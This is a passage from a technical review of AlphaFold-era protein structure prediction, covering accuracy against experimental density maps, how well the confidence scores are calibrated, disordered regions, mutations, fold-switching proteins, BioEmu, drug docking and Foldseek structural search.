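Researchers usually measure how common such mistakes are by comparing predictions with the models in the PDB. But a PDB model is an interpretation of data, and CASP14 had shown that a mismatch can come from an error in the experiment. Some researchers had argued that AlphaFold's predictions might be more accurate than the deposited models. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023) by comparing both with density maps.

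An ordinary crystallographic map would have been biased towards the deposited model, because its phases come partly from that model. The team instead used maps it had calculated with predictions, not the deposited models, in its earlier test on 215 crystal structures. It kept the 102 best maps, those with an R-free of 0.30 or lower. Any bias left in these maps should favour the predictions.

The deposited models still matched the maps much better than the predictions did. Their average correlation with the maps was 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions, where 1 is a perfect match. Where the two disagreed, the deposited model was usually closer to what was in the crystal.

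Part of the difference came from gentle bending of the whole chain and from shifts between domains. To measure this, the team "morphed" each prediction toward the deposited model. It worked out the shift that would put each alpha carbon in the right place, then moved every atom by a weighted average of the shifts around it:

$$v(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,v_i}{\sum_i w_i}\qquad\qquad w_i=e^{-|y_i-x|^2/u^2}$$

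Here x is the atom's position, v_i is the shift needed at alpha carbon i, y_i is that carbon's position and u is usually 15 Å. An alpha carbon 15 Å away gets 37% of the weight of one at the atom's own position, and one 30 Å away gets 2%. Each atom therefore moves with its surroundings, which straightens large bends but leaves local errors in place. Morphing raised the average correlation from 0.56 to 0.67, which closed just over a third of the gap. Most of the remaining gap must have come from more local errors.

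Two crystal structures of the same protein also differ, because neighbouring molecules press on it in different places. To see how much of the disagreement this could explain, the team compared 926 pairs of high-resolution structures in which the same protein had crystallized with different packings.

| | Prediction and deposited model | Same protein in two crystal forms |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference between alpha carbons, whole chain | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
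| The same after morphing | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Typical difference in distance between atoms about 50 Å apart | 0.7 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains incompatible with the map | 7% | 2% |

For the side-chain comparison, the team attached each predicted side chain to the deposited backbone, so that backbone errors would not count against it. They left out residues with a pLDDT below 70 and those touching a neighbouring molecule in the crystal. The 7% is a minimum, because the team counted a side chain as incompatible only if there was less than a 1% chance that it fitted the map as well as the deposited one. In one protein, the density averaged 2.8 at the atoms of a deposited arginine side chain and 0.1 at their predicted positions, on a scale where the average for the whole map is 0.

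AlphaFold's predictions were no more reliable for the residues that mattered to biologists. The papers describing the 102 structures discussed 733 residues by name, and AlphaFold had placed the side chains of 53 of them, again 7%, in positions incompatible with the data.

The team also sorted the errors in alpha-carbon position by confidence score.

| pLDDT | Median error | Share of residues more than 2 Å out |
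|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Most prediction errors were small and a few were very large, so the median error and the share of large errors are more informative than the average.

The team measured the errors behind the 10% in the top row after superimposing whole chains, so a correctly folded domain at the wrong angle counts as an error even though its high pLDDT is justified. The 10% therefore does not mean that pLDDT is badly calibrated. It shows the risk to a user who reads pLDDT as a measure of position and does not check the PAE.

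The sample was also unusual in that 86% of its residues had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% in the human proteome. Few residues scored below 80, so the lower rows of the table are less certain. The team predicted every protein as a single chain, including some that exist only in pairs. One such protein swaps a segment with its partner, but AlphaFold predicted a compact single molecule.

### Whether a crystal is the right standard

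A crystal structure shows a protein in one set of conditions, packed against copies of itself, so a prediction that disagrees with it might be closer to the protein's shape in solution or in a cell. In one structure that Terwilliger and colleagues examined, the density map broke off near where the prediction differed, which suggests the chain takes more than one path there. The prediction may have shown one of the less common paths.

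*AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Google DeepMind staff, collects evidence on how well predictions match proteins outside crystals. Fowler and Williamson compared AlphaFold predictions with deposited NMR structures for 904 human proteins. The prediction fitted the NMR data significantly better in 30% of cases, and the deposited structure was better in 2%. Other researchers used reagents that chemically link nearby residues inside cells. In human cells, 92% of the links within single chains were consistent with confident predictions of proteins that had no experimental structure, compared with 89% to 99% for PDB structures. In the cilia of a single-celled organism, the rate for predictions was 86%, and most of the violations were between domains or in regions with low confidence.

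These results are good evidence that confident predictions usually have the right overall fold in cells. They provide little evidence about finer detail, because a chemical link shows only that two residues are within reach of each other. An error such as a rotated side chain or a shift of 1 Å would go undetected. NMR structures are also often less precise than crystal structures, so they are easier to improve on.

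Crystal packing seems to account for only part of AlphaFold's measured error. When the same protein was crystallised with different neighbours, its alpha carbons typically shifted by 0.3 Å, half the median error of AlphaFold's most confident residues. The comparison included only crystals, however, so it cannot rule out an effect common to all of them.

Terwilliger and colleagues advised biologists to treat predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and to verify the details by experiment, especially those involving ligands or other partners that the prediction left out. In the 2023 editorial *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, Read, Baker and colleagues also argued that the field still needed experiments.

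### How well the scores are calibrated

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the actual accuracy on average. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested pLDDT on 2.8 million residues from 10,215 recent PDB chains. The line that best fitted the results was

$$\text{actual lDDT}=0.967\times\text{pLDDT}+1.9$$

This gives an average accuracy of 89 for residues with a pLDDT of 90, and 50 for those with a pLDDT of 50. The correlation for individual residues was 0.73, so many were more or less accurate than their scores suggested. That correlation was close to the one from DeepMind's earlier test on whole chains.

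Independent tests also supported AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates. The assessors of the 2022 CASP round, in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, ranked the estimates from AlphaFold 2 and ColabFold among the most accurate available, with those from ESMFold a little less accurate. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin (2024), in *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality*, examined 490 models of single-chain proteins from that round. They found a correlation of 0.97 between a model's average pLDDT and its actual accuracy. This is much higher than in DeepMind's own tests, but the models covered only 26 proteins.

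The scores were less reliable for complexes of several chains, where the correlation fell to 0.67. The largest overestimates were for poor models, and in the worst case pLDDT was 74 points too high.

Edmunds and colleagues also found that the scores became more erratic when researchers fed a finished model back into AlphaFold as a template. In their earlier work, this had sometimes raised pLDDT by up to 40 points, more than they thought the models had improved. Crystallographers who use repeated prediction can check each new model against their experimental data, but someone without such data might take the higher score as proof of a better structure.

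The evidence on PAE is less direct. A full test would group pairs of residues by their PAE and measure the actual errors in each group, but researchers have more often tested pTM, the related score for the whole structure. On 151 chains of more than 800 residues, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between pTM and the true score. This is good evidence that the PAE table as a whole contains useful information, but it does not establish that a PAE of 5 Å for a particular pair means an error of about 5 Å. Even among models with a pTM above 0.8, up to a third had their domains in the wrong orientation, according to a CASP15 group's report cited by Edmunds and colleagues.

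A high PAE may sometimes reflect real movement. *AlphaFold2 models indicate that protein sequence determines both structure and dynamics* reports that the PAE of GNE, a human enzyme with two domains, is associated with the enzyme's motion in a computer simulation.

### What a 10% error rate means in practice

Suppose a biochemist is studying one enzyme whose active site has ten residues, all with a pLDDT above 90. Each has a 10% chance of being more than 2 Å out of place. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error would be

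$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

However, errors tend to occur together, because a misplaced loop carries all its residues with it. If the ten residues were always either all right or all wrong, the chance of an error among them would be only 10%. The true chance lies between 10% and the figure for independent errors. Some of these errors would also be harmless, because a domain that moves as a unit takes its active site along without changing the site's shape.

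Side chains matter more for an enzyme's chemistry. At the minimum error rate of 7%, the chance that at least one of the ten side chains is wrong is between 7% and 52%, again depending on how the errors cluster. The biochemist cannot tell from the scores which residue is wrong. If a proposed mechanism depends on one contact, that contact is worth checking before building a project on it, for example by mutating the residue or solving the structure.

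Suppose a bioinformatician looks for a feature in a million proteins, checking one residue in each that was predicted with very high confidence. About 100,000 of these residues will be misplaced. Whether that matters depends on how common the feature is. Assume that a misplaced residue always hides a feature that is really there and, where there is none, creates a false one 1% of the time.

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
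|---|---|---|
| Proteins that really have it | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly found | 270,000 | 900 |
| False hits | 700 | 999 |
| Share of hits that are real | 99.7% | 47% |

The survey gives a usable estimate for the common feature, about 10% too low. For the rare feature, more than half of the hits are false. Surveying more proteins would not help, because the same errors would recur at the same rate. The bioinformatician could instead compare a few hundred of the predictions with experimental structures, estimate the error rate and correct the totals. For the rare feature, someone would have to check the individual hits.

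### Low confidence and disorder

AlphaFold usually gives a low pLDDT to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues tested how well the score could identify these regions on CAID, a public benchmark. A randomly chosen disordered residue had a lower pLDDT than a randomly chosen ordered one about 90% of the time, which made pLDDT competitive with the best programs designed for the task. Piovesan, Monzon and Tosatto (2022), in *Intrinsic protein disorder and conditional folding in AlphaFoldDB*, also found it highly competitive on CAID data.

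AlphaFold's success at predicting disorder may be partly circular. According to the community assessment, researchers often define a region as disordered because it is missing from crystal structures, and AlphaFold learned mainly from crystal structures.

Low pLDDT scores can also have causes other than disorder. *Real-time structure search and structure classification for AlphaFold protein models* found that 36.5% of the residues in its predictions had a pLDDT of 70 or below, and 25% had 50 or below. Two programs that predict disorder from sequence classed only 14% to 18% as disordered. Some of the other low-scoring residues probably fold only as part of a complex. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues found that AlphaFold was much less accurate for chains that made many of their contacts with other proteins.

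Other predictions are better than their confidence scores suggest. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* examined 48 human proteins that had no high-confidence AlphaFold 2 model but had an experimental structure released after AlphaFold's training cutoff. The AlphaFold models had an average TM-score of 0.63. A score above 0.5 generally means that the overall fold is right, so discarding every low-confidence model would have lost some correct folds.

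### Regions that fold only under some conditions

AlphaFold gives some disordered regions high confidence scores. In *Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2*, Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues (2023) used a separate program that classed about 3.5 million residues in human proteins, a third of the total, as disordered. AlphaFold gave 14.3% of these a pLDDT of at least 70, and 4.5% a pLDDT of at least 90. Among regions that experiments had shown to be disordered, almost 30% of residues scored 70 or more.

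Many of these regions fold when they bind a partner or when the cell attaches a chemical group to them, and AlphaFold often predicts the folded form. For example, AlphaFold confidently predicts a long helix in alpha-synuclein, a protein involved in Parkinson's disease. NMR shows no stable structure when the protein is free in solution, but the helix forms when the protein binds to fatty membranes.

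AlphaFold's model of 4E-BP2, a protein that helps control protein synthesis, combines features of two forms that do not exist at the same time. The protein folds into a sheet after the cell adds phosphate groups, and part of it forms a helix when it binds another protein. The predicted sheet matches the experimental structure to within 0.35 Å, but the protein probably never takes the full predicted shape.

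Alderson and colleagues ran four programs that predict disorder from sequence. Three classed alpha-synuclein as mostly ordered, and two did the same for 4E-BP2, so a careful user could have run such a check, seen apparent support for the AlphaFold models, and missed both problems.

The team then tested whether pLDDT could separate regions that fold under some conditions from those that stay disordered. It compared about 1,400 regions known to fold with about 500 that NMR had shown to be disordered and were not known to fold. A residue from the folding group scored higher than one from the disordered group 76% of the time, but this ranged from 63% to 93% depending on which database supplied the examples. In *How AlphaFold2 Predicts Conditionally Folding Regions*, Anbo, Sakuma and colleagues (2023) likewise found that AlphaFold's models matched some known conditionally folding regions very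 well and others poorly.

Only about 4% of the high-scoring disordered regions resembled any sequence in the PDB, so AlphaFold had not simply copied these structures from it. The high-scoring regions had changed less in sequence during evolution than other disordered regions, which gave AlphaFold better alignments to work from.

From these results, Alderson and colleagues estimated that 15% to 25% of human disordered regions fold under some conditions. The lower figure is roughly the share of these regions that AlphaFold predicted with confidence. AlphaFold recognized only about 60% of the regions already known to fold this way, so the team divided 0.15 by 0.60 to get the upper figure. The calculation does not account for confidently predicted regions that never fold, because nobody knows how many there are. If the estimate is about right, most human disordered regions work without taking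 a fixed shape, and no single predicted structure can describe them.

The team left out pLDDT scores between 50 and 70. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* examines this range and distinguishes two kinds of region that a single cut-off at 70 discards. Many regions with good alignments probably fold when they bind a partner, while those with poor alignments only look structured.

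### Reporting, training and misreading

Guides for biologists soon explained how to read the scores. *The AlphaFold Database of Protein Structures*, published in 2022, advises readers to check the PAE plot alongside pLDDT before relying on the positions of domains, and to look for supporting evidence such as a low-resolution experimental structure. *Challenges in bridging the gap between protein structure prediction and functional interpretation* says that the people who provide prediction tools and databases are responsible for teaching new users. *Cracking AlphaFold2* describes an undergraduate biochemistry module in which students learn what pLDDT measures and plot it for each residue of a prediction.

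*Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, a 2025 review, asks anyone who publishes a prediction that is not in a public database to provide the pLDDT and PAE scores, the model files and details of how they made the prediction. At a minimum, their paper should show the scores in a figure, although readers need the files to check a particular residue.

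It is unclear how many authors follow such advice or how often reviewers and journals insist on it. Finding out would require comparing the claims in a large sample of papers with the confidence scores of the residues they depend on. Some misunderstandings do reach print. *Genome evolution of Kaposi sarcoma-associated herpesvirus (KSHV)*, published in 2025, correctly explains that a low PAE between two domains means confidence in their arrangement, but it also states that proteins with more and closer relatives will have higher PAE scores. A higher PAE means a larger expected error, whereas additional related sequences usually make a prediction more accurate, or at least no worse.

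## 2021 to 2025: Mutations, alternative shapes and drug binding

AlphaFold 2 predicts one structure for each sequence. An accurate structure helps a geneticist work out whether a mutation will make a protein unfold, or a chemist work out which molecules will bind to it, but it isn't enough to answer either question.

### Mutations that barely change the prediction

A missense mutation replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. *GTExome*, a paper on modelling the common ones, reports that more than 71 million are possible in humans, too many for laboratories to test them all. An obvious shortcut was to give AlphaFold the mutated sequence and see how the predicted structure changed.

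In 2022 Buel and Walters tried this on three proteins, including BRCA1, whose mutations can cause breast cancer. Each protein had a known mutation that disrupts the packing of its backbone. *GTExome* reports that AlphaFold did not predict the changes seen in experiments.

The multiple sequence alignment is probably the main reason. It often contains hundreds or thousands of related sequences, and a mutation changes one amino acid in one of them, so the rest of the alignment still describes a family of proteins that fold normally. The training data also contribute, because a protein that fails to fold rarely yields a structure to deposit in the PDB.

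Removing the alignment doesn't fully solve this. In tests described by Chakravarty, Miller and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space*, AlphaFold 3 often predicted nearly the same structure after extensive changes to a sequence. ESMFold, which needs no alignment, was more sensitive to these changes, but its predictions still depended heavily on similarity to its training structures.

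A mutation might lower AlphaFold's confidence even where the predicted coordinates stayed the same. Pak, Markhieva and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Using AlphaFold to predict the impact of single mutations on protein stability*, using 1,154 mutations in 73 proteins. Other laboratories had already measured each mutation's effect on stability. The team compared AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, for each normal protein and its mutant, expecting the largest drops for the most damaging mutations.

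The change in pLDDT at the mutated residue correlated only weakly with the change in stability (−0.17), accounting for about 3% of its variation. The average pLDDT of the whole protein did not correlate with the change in stability. The score at the mutated residue did fall for 87% of the destabilizing mutations, but the size of the drop was unrelated to the size of the loss in stability. Changes in pLDDT were just as poor at predicting the brightness of 796 mutants of green fluorescent protein, which glows only when it folds properly.

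The AlphaFold Database's website had already warned users that nobody had validated AlphaFold for predicting the effects of mutations. Pak and colleagues still thought the test was fair. A protein keeps its shape because that shape is stable, so they reasoned that if a program had learned why proteins fold, its output should change when a mutation stops a protein from folding.

An unchanged prediction can nevertheless be correct. *Rosetta Energy Analysis of AlphaFold2 models* points out that many mutations make a protein less stable without distorting its structure. The fraction of molecules that are folded at any moment is

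$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta G/RT}}$$

where ΔG is the free energy needed to unfold the protein and RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature. Suppose a protein has a ΔG of 5 kcal/mol. A mutation that removes 3 of these leaves 97% of the molecules folded, and the normal structure still describes them well. A mutation that removes 6 leaves only 16% folded. AlphaFold may predict the same structure in both cases, so the user cannot tell a protein that has lost some of its safety margin from one that has mostly unfolded.

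AlphaFold is more useful for studying mutations when biologists predict the normal protein's structure and give it to a program designed to estimate the mutations' effects. *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* tested three such programs on 33 proteins, for which experiments had measured the effects of 117,135 mutations. The programs did at least as well with AlphaFold's structures as with experimental ones, though less well in regions with a pLDDT below 50. However, these programs are only moderately accurate with any structure, and Pak and colleagues cite correlations of 0.59 or less between predicted and measured changes in stability.

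AlphaMissense, a program from Google DeepMind, scores how likely a missense mutation is to be harmful without predicting the mutant's structure. *Elucidating the Role of Wildtype and Variant FGFR2 Structural Dynamics* explains that its network resembles AlphaFold 2's, but that training also hides amino acids in the alignment and makes the network predict them. The network therefore learns which amino acids evolution tolerates at each position. The alignment, which obscures a mutation's effect in AlphaFold 2's predictions, is useful here because a substitution that never appears in related proteins is more likely to be harmful. The score does not show whether the mutation unfolds the protein, blocks its active site or weakens its binding to a partner.

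### Finding a second fold

Many proteins work by changing shape. Usually whole domains or short loops move, and the helices and sheets stay intact, but in fold-switching proteins part of the chain refolds completely. For example, KaiB, part of the daily clock of some bacteria, rearranges about 40 of its 108 residues when it binds its partner at night.

When researchers gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of KaiB from a heat-loving bacterium, it predicted the night form, although the protein usually takes the day form on its own. Rerunning AlphaFold 2 on the same alignment seldom helps, because it gives almost the same answer each time.

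DeepMind had faced a similar problem with the transporter LmrP at CASP14 and had obtained its second shape partly by cutting the alignment to 30 sequences. In 2022 del Alamo and colleagues showed that randomly thinning the alignment could reveal alternative shapes of other transporters and receptors. *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* suggests that this may work because the full alignment can contain evidence for several shapes, and a small random sample may favour one that the full set obscures.

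In *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (2023), Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues chose the samples more deliberately. They noticed that AlphaFold 2 predicted KaiB's day form from the 50 most similar sequences but its night form from the top 100. Their method, AF-Cluster, groups similar sequences in the alignment and makes a separate prediction from each group. For KaiB, the most confident predictions included both forms. Random samples of ten sequences gave the day form only once in 500 attempts.

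The team then tested two predictions in the laboratory. One was AF-Cluster's prediction that a little-studied KaiB from another bacterium would stay mainly in the night form. The protein's structure, which the team determined by NMR, confirmed this and differed from the predicted structure by about 1.9 Å.

For the second test, the team looked for mutations that would switch a KaiB protein from the day form to the night form. They compared the sequence groups that gave each form, picked the eight residues that differed most, and tried every combination of them in AlphaFold 2 without an alignment. Three mutations were enough to change the prediction. In the real protein, the same three raised the share of molecules in the night form from 11% to 86%.

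AlphaFold 2 can therefore respond correctly to mutations in at least one protein when it is not given an alignment that obscures them. But the team had chosen these mutations because AlphaFold responded to them, so the result does not show that it can predict the effect of an arbitrary mutation.

Wayment-Steele and colleagues also warned against using AF-Cluster to estimate how common each form is. The night form had the higher pLDDT even in a protein that is usually in the day form. The number of groups that yield a form depends on which related proteins evolved and have been sequenced, not on how much time the protein spends in that form.

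### A test on 92 fold-switching proteins

KaiB was a single success, and earlier studies had tried such methods on no more than 16 proteins each. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues tested several of these methods on 92 fold-switching proteins. Each protein had two experimentally determined structures, and AlphaFold 2's training data probably included both. The researchers counted a method as successful on a protein only if it produced both folds.

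| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold 2, version for complexes | 12 |
| SPEACH_AF, which masks columns of the alignment | 7 |
| AF-Cluster | 18 |
| AlphaFold 3 | 7 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

Reaching the combined total of 35% took more than 280,000 predictions. A user with a new protein would also have to recognize the correct structures among the rest, and the confidence scores made this harder. About 30% of all AF-Cluster predictions matched neither experimental structure, compared with nearly 70% of its highest-ranked ones. When the researchers used AlphaFold 2 to score the two experimental structures of each protein, it gave the more stable one the better score half the time.

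The methods did worse on seven proteins whose second structure was not in the training data. They succeeded on one of the seven in about 280,000 more predictions. Five of the seven were distant relatives of a protein whose two forms were probably both in AlphaFold's training data, and the success was the one whose refolding part was most similar in sequence to that protein's. Seven is a small sample, and one of the seven may not switch folds at all. AF-Cluster did produce both folds for four of the proteins, but it gave the second fold very low confidence. It also predicted that fold for two related proteins that do not switch.

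### The dispute over memorization

Chakravarty and colleagues argued that AlphaFold 2 had succeeded with some of these proteins by memorizing their structures. Their clearest evidence came from RfaH, a bacterial protein that helps control gene activity. Its tail forms a bundle of helices when packed against the rest of the protein and refolds into a sheet when released.

The researchers gave AlphaFold 2 the sequence of the tail alone, without an alignment, and limited it to one pass. All 25 predictions were helical, but in the laboratory the isolated tail folds into a sheet. Without related sequences, the network had apparently linked the tail's sequence to the helical structure in its training data, where the rest of the protein was present.

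Most of the criticism of AF-Cluster came from one group, led by Lauren Porter at the US National Institutes of Health. The group's 2024 preprint, *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2* (Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues), argued that random sampling worked better than clustering. This challenged the idea that each cluster of sequences contained a distinct evolutionary signal for one fold. *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint in 2025.

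Wayment-Steele and her colleagues replied with a test on RfaH and another fold-switching protein, Mad2. They took the 12 of 345 sequence groups that gave a correct fold at least half the time and shuffled the amino acids within each column of the alignment. This preserved each amino acid's frequency at each position but broke the correlations between positions that AlphaFold 2 uses to infer contacts. Correct predictions became less frequent, so the team concluded that these correlations mattered.

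Lee and Porter (2026) answered in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that the important question was whether AlphaFold needed to have already seen the second fold. They used CFold, a version of the AlphaFold 2 network that Bryant and Noé had retrained without the alternative structures. CFold made 1,200 predictions from the same 12 groups, and none matched an experimental structure. CFold could predict one fold of each protein from the full alignment, so it had not simply failed to learn from related sequences.

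The two results are compatible. In the shuffling test, links between positions affected which fold AlphaFold 2 predicted. In the CFold test, the links in a small group of sequences were not enough for a network to predict a fold that was absent from its training data. AlphaFold 2 may use the alignment to select among folds it learned in training. This remains an inference, because CFold was trained on fewer structures and may be worse at using small alignments.

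The groups also disagree about KaiB. Wayment-Steele and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 2 predicted the wrong form of their little-studied variant from its sequence alone, which suggests that the related sequences supplied necessary information. Chakravarty and colleagues reported reproducing all of AF-Cluster's KaiB predictions from single sequences.

Memorization matters less for smaller changes of shape. CFold correctly predicted 57% of the alternative structures that Bryant and Noé had withheld from training, mostly ones in which domains moved or short stretches rearranged. These movements leave most contacts between residues in place, so the same evolutionary evidence fits both shapes. Prediction is therefore more likely to help a biologist studying a transporter that opens and closes than one looking for an unknown fold switch.

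By 2025 developers were building methods on both explanations. In *Leveraging Sequence Purification for Accurate Prediction of Multiple Conformational States with AlphaFold2*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the sequences that carry evolutionary evidence for each shape. In *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association*, Lee, Schafer and colleagues (2025) used what AlphaFold had memorized. Their program, CF-random, gives the network very small random alignments, which makes it more likely to link a sequence to other structures it has learned. CF-random found more alternative shapes than earlier AlphaFold-based methods. Its results suggested that up to 5% of the proteins in *E. coli* may switch folds, though laboratories would have to confirm each candidate.

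### Estimating how common each shape is

A set of possible shapes is still not enough to explain what many mutations and drugs do. The three KaiB mutations created no new shape. They changed the proportions of two that already existed. The proportions depend on the difference in free energy between the shapes:

$$\Delta G_{AB}=-RT\,\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

where p is the share of molecules in each shape. Researchers can estimate these shares by molecular dynamics, which calculates the forces on every atom and moves the atoms in tiny steps. According to *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*, simulating a single millisecond takes about 10¹² steps, and many proteins change shape more slowly than that.

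BioEmu, from Microsoft Research, learns from finished simulations and then generates protein structures without simulating each step of the motion. Noé's *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with BioEmu* describes training it on more than 200 milliseconds of simulation, together with static structures and measurements of protein stability. BioEmu generates thousands of separate structures an hour on one graphics processor. If it has learned the right proportions, a shape that a protein takes 20% of the time should appear in about 20% of the structures.

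BioEmu's developers report an accuracy of about 1 kcal/mol. By the formula above, an error that size changes the ratio between two shapes by a factor of about 5.4, so two equally common shapes could come out as 84% and 16%. BioEmu can usually tell a common shape from a very rare one, but it may rank two common ones in the wrong order. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that the accuracy figure applies to differences between shapes found in simulations and to the effects of single mutations on stability. The figure does not cover how tightly a drug binds or how fast a protein changes shape.

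BioEmu can also fail where AlphaFold does. Human pro-interleukin-18, the inactive form of an immune protein, has a structure unlike that of the mature protein. Chakravarty and colleagues report in a 2026 perspective that AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and BioEmu all predicted structures more than 20 Å from the experimental one. Generating more structures around these predictions would not correct the error. Researchers later got close to the right structure by editing the alignment given to AlphaFold, so the alignment contained at least some of the necessary evidence.

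In November 2026, *BioEmu2*, by Gastegger, Foster and colleagues at Microsoft, extended the approach to proteins with ligands and other partners. The team tested it on adenylate kinase, an enzyme that closes around two small molecules. With both molecules present, the enzyme closed within 50 simulated microseconds in about 40% of 50 runs. Without them it never closed, so the model had captured the effect of the ligands as well as the open and closed shapes.

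In tests by Gastegger and colleagues on proteins and protein complexes, samples from BioEmu2 contained about half as many shapes as molecular dynamics samples of the same size. Its errors in free energy were between 0.7 and 1.2 kcal/mol. These figures measure agreement with simulations, which also have errors. The original BioEmu was still better for single proteins, probably because its developers had also tuned it on measured stabilities. Gastegger and colleagues do not yet claim that BioEmu2 accurately predicts the speed of slow changes such as folding.

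### Docking drugs into predicted structures

A docking program tries a small molecule in many positions inside a protein's pocket and scores how well it fits in each. Chemists use docking to predict how a known drug binds and to search large libraries for molecules worth testing. AlphaFold 2's structures have given disappointing results for predicting how drugs bind, but sometimes good ones for searching libraries.

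In *How accurately can one predict drug binding modes using AlphaFold models?*, Karelina, Noh and Dror (2023) tested predictions of how drugs bind to G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), a family that more than a third of approved drugs target. This kind of test is retrospective, because researchers already know the drug's position from an experimental structure. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, the binding pockets in AlphaFold 2's models are highly accurate, but docking into them predicts a drug's position no better than docking into traditional homology models, and less well than docking into experimental structures.

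*Artificial intelligence and ultra-high performance computing methods and experiments for drug discovery* cites a broader comparison with a similar result. When researchers docked known ligands back into their binding sites, they succeeded about 20% of the time with AlphaFold 2 models and 40% with crystal structures. One side chain pointing into the pocket can block the ligand's correct position, even if the rest of the pocket is right. AlphaFold 2 also predicts the protein without its ligand, and many pockets change shape when a ligand binds. Retrospective tests can favour crystal structures that contain the drug, because their pockets are already shaped around it.

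In a prospective test, researchers choose new molecules by docking, then buy or make them and measure whether they work. *AlphaFold accelerated discovery of psychotropic agonists targeting the trace amine–associated receptor 1* describes such a test on TAAR1, a GPCR of interest for psychiatric drugs. The researchers docked a chemical library into an AlphaFold model and a homology model of the receptor, then tested the top-ranked compounds from each.

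| Structure used for docking | Compounds tested | Compounds that activated TAAR1 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold model | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Homology model | 32 | 7 | 22% |

The difference of 38 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The most potent hits from the AlphaFold model were active at 0.03 micromolar, which is promising for a first search. But the comparison was with a homology model, so it does not show whether an experimental structure would have done even better.

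Other searches have had less success. *Combining AlphaFold with Focused Virtual Library Design* reports a small search for molecules that block CCR2 and CCR5, two receptors on immune cells. Of 18 compounds made and tested, one clearly inhibited CCR5 and three bound CCR2 moderately well. The researchers still found the AlphaFold models useful but advised chemists to inspect the binding pocket first and adjust its residues if necessary. The two projects used different libraries and counted hits differently, so the difference in their hit rates does not show how much the quality of the predictions varied.

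A structure that is poor at placing known drugs can still give a high hit rate in a search, because the search does not need to find every molecule that binds. Suppose a library contains 1,000 molecules that bind to a protein. Docking ranks 400 of them near the top with an experimental structure, but only 200 with a predicted one. If 200 molecules that do not bind also rank near the top in each case, the hit rates are 67% and 50%. A chemist who tests 30 compounds from each list can expect 20 hits from the experimental structure and 15 from the prediction, which is still plenty to develop.

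Proteins also move, so a predicted pocket that differs from the crystal structure may still resemble a shape the protein sometimes takes. Docking would then favour molecules that fit this other shape, and some of them might bind well. In a retrospective test, the same difference would count as an error, because the test checks only whether docking places a known drug where the crystal structure shows it. Chemists improving a hit usually need to know exactly how it sits in the pocket, and for that a docked position in an AlphaFold 2 model is a weak substitute for an experimental structure with the molecule bound.

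## 2021 to 2026: New questions about whole proteomes and protein interactions

Once nearly every catalogued protein had a predicted structure, biologists could go beyond questions about single proteins, such as mutations, changes of shape and drug binding, and compare millions of proteins at once. They searched for distantly related proteins, counted how many kinds of structure exist and looked for pairs that bind each other.

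### Searching by shape

Related proteins often keep a similar shape long after their sequences have diverged, so a search by structure can find relatives that a search by sequence misses. Existing structural search programs were far too slow for the new databases. TM-align, a popular one, would need a month on one processor core to compare a single protein with 100 million structures. Comparing all 100 million with one another would take 10,000 years on 1,000 cores. MMseqs2, the program that finds related sequences for ColabFold, could do the same for 100 million sequences in about a week on the same computers.

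Much of the difference comes from how the programs score a match. A structure program usually lays one protein over the other, so changing the alignment in one place shifts the whole fit and changes the score everywhere. A sequence program scores each position separately. It can also discard most of the database at the start by looking for short matching stretches.

*Fast and accurate protein structure search with Foldseek* (van Kempen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that turns each structure into a string of letters so that fast sequence-search methods work on it. Each residue is represented by one letter from a 20-letter alphabet called 3Di.

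To choose a residue's letter, Foldseek finds the residue closest to it in space, which may be far away along the chain. It then calculates ten numbers that describe how the backbone segments around the two residues are arranged relative to each other: seven angles, the distance between the residues' alpha carbons and two measures of their separation in the sequence. A small neural network converts the ten numbers into a letter. The developers trained it so that corresponding residues in related proteins would tend to receive the same letter.

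Most earlier structural alphabets described how the backbone bends over three to five consecutive residues. Their letters were most informative in loops, which vary a lot between related proteins. Foldseek's letters are most informative in the protein's core, which evolution tends to preserve.

Foldseek first looks for two similar "words" of six or seven letters that are the same distance apart in both strings. An alphabet of 20 letters allows 64 million six-letter words, so unrelated structures rarely pass this test by chance. Foldseek fully aligns only the best candidates, scoring both the 3Di letters and the amino acids. It then repeats the alignment with the search string reversed and subtracts that score, because a match that scores just as well backwards is not evidence of a relationship.

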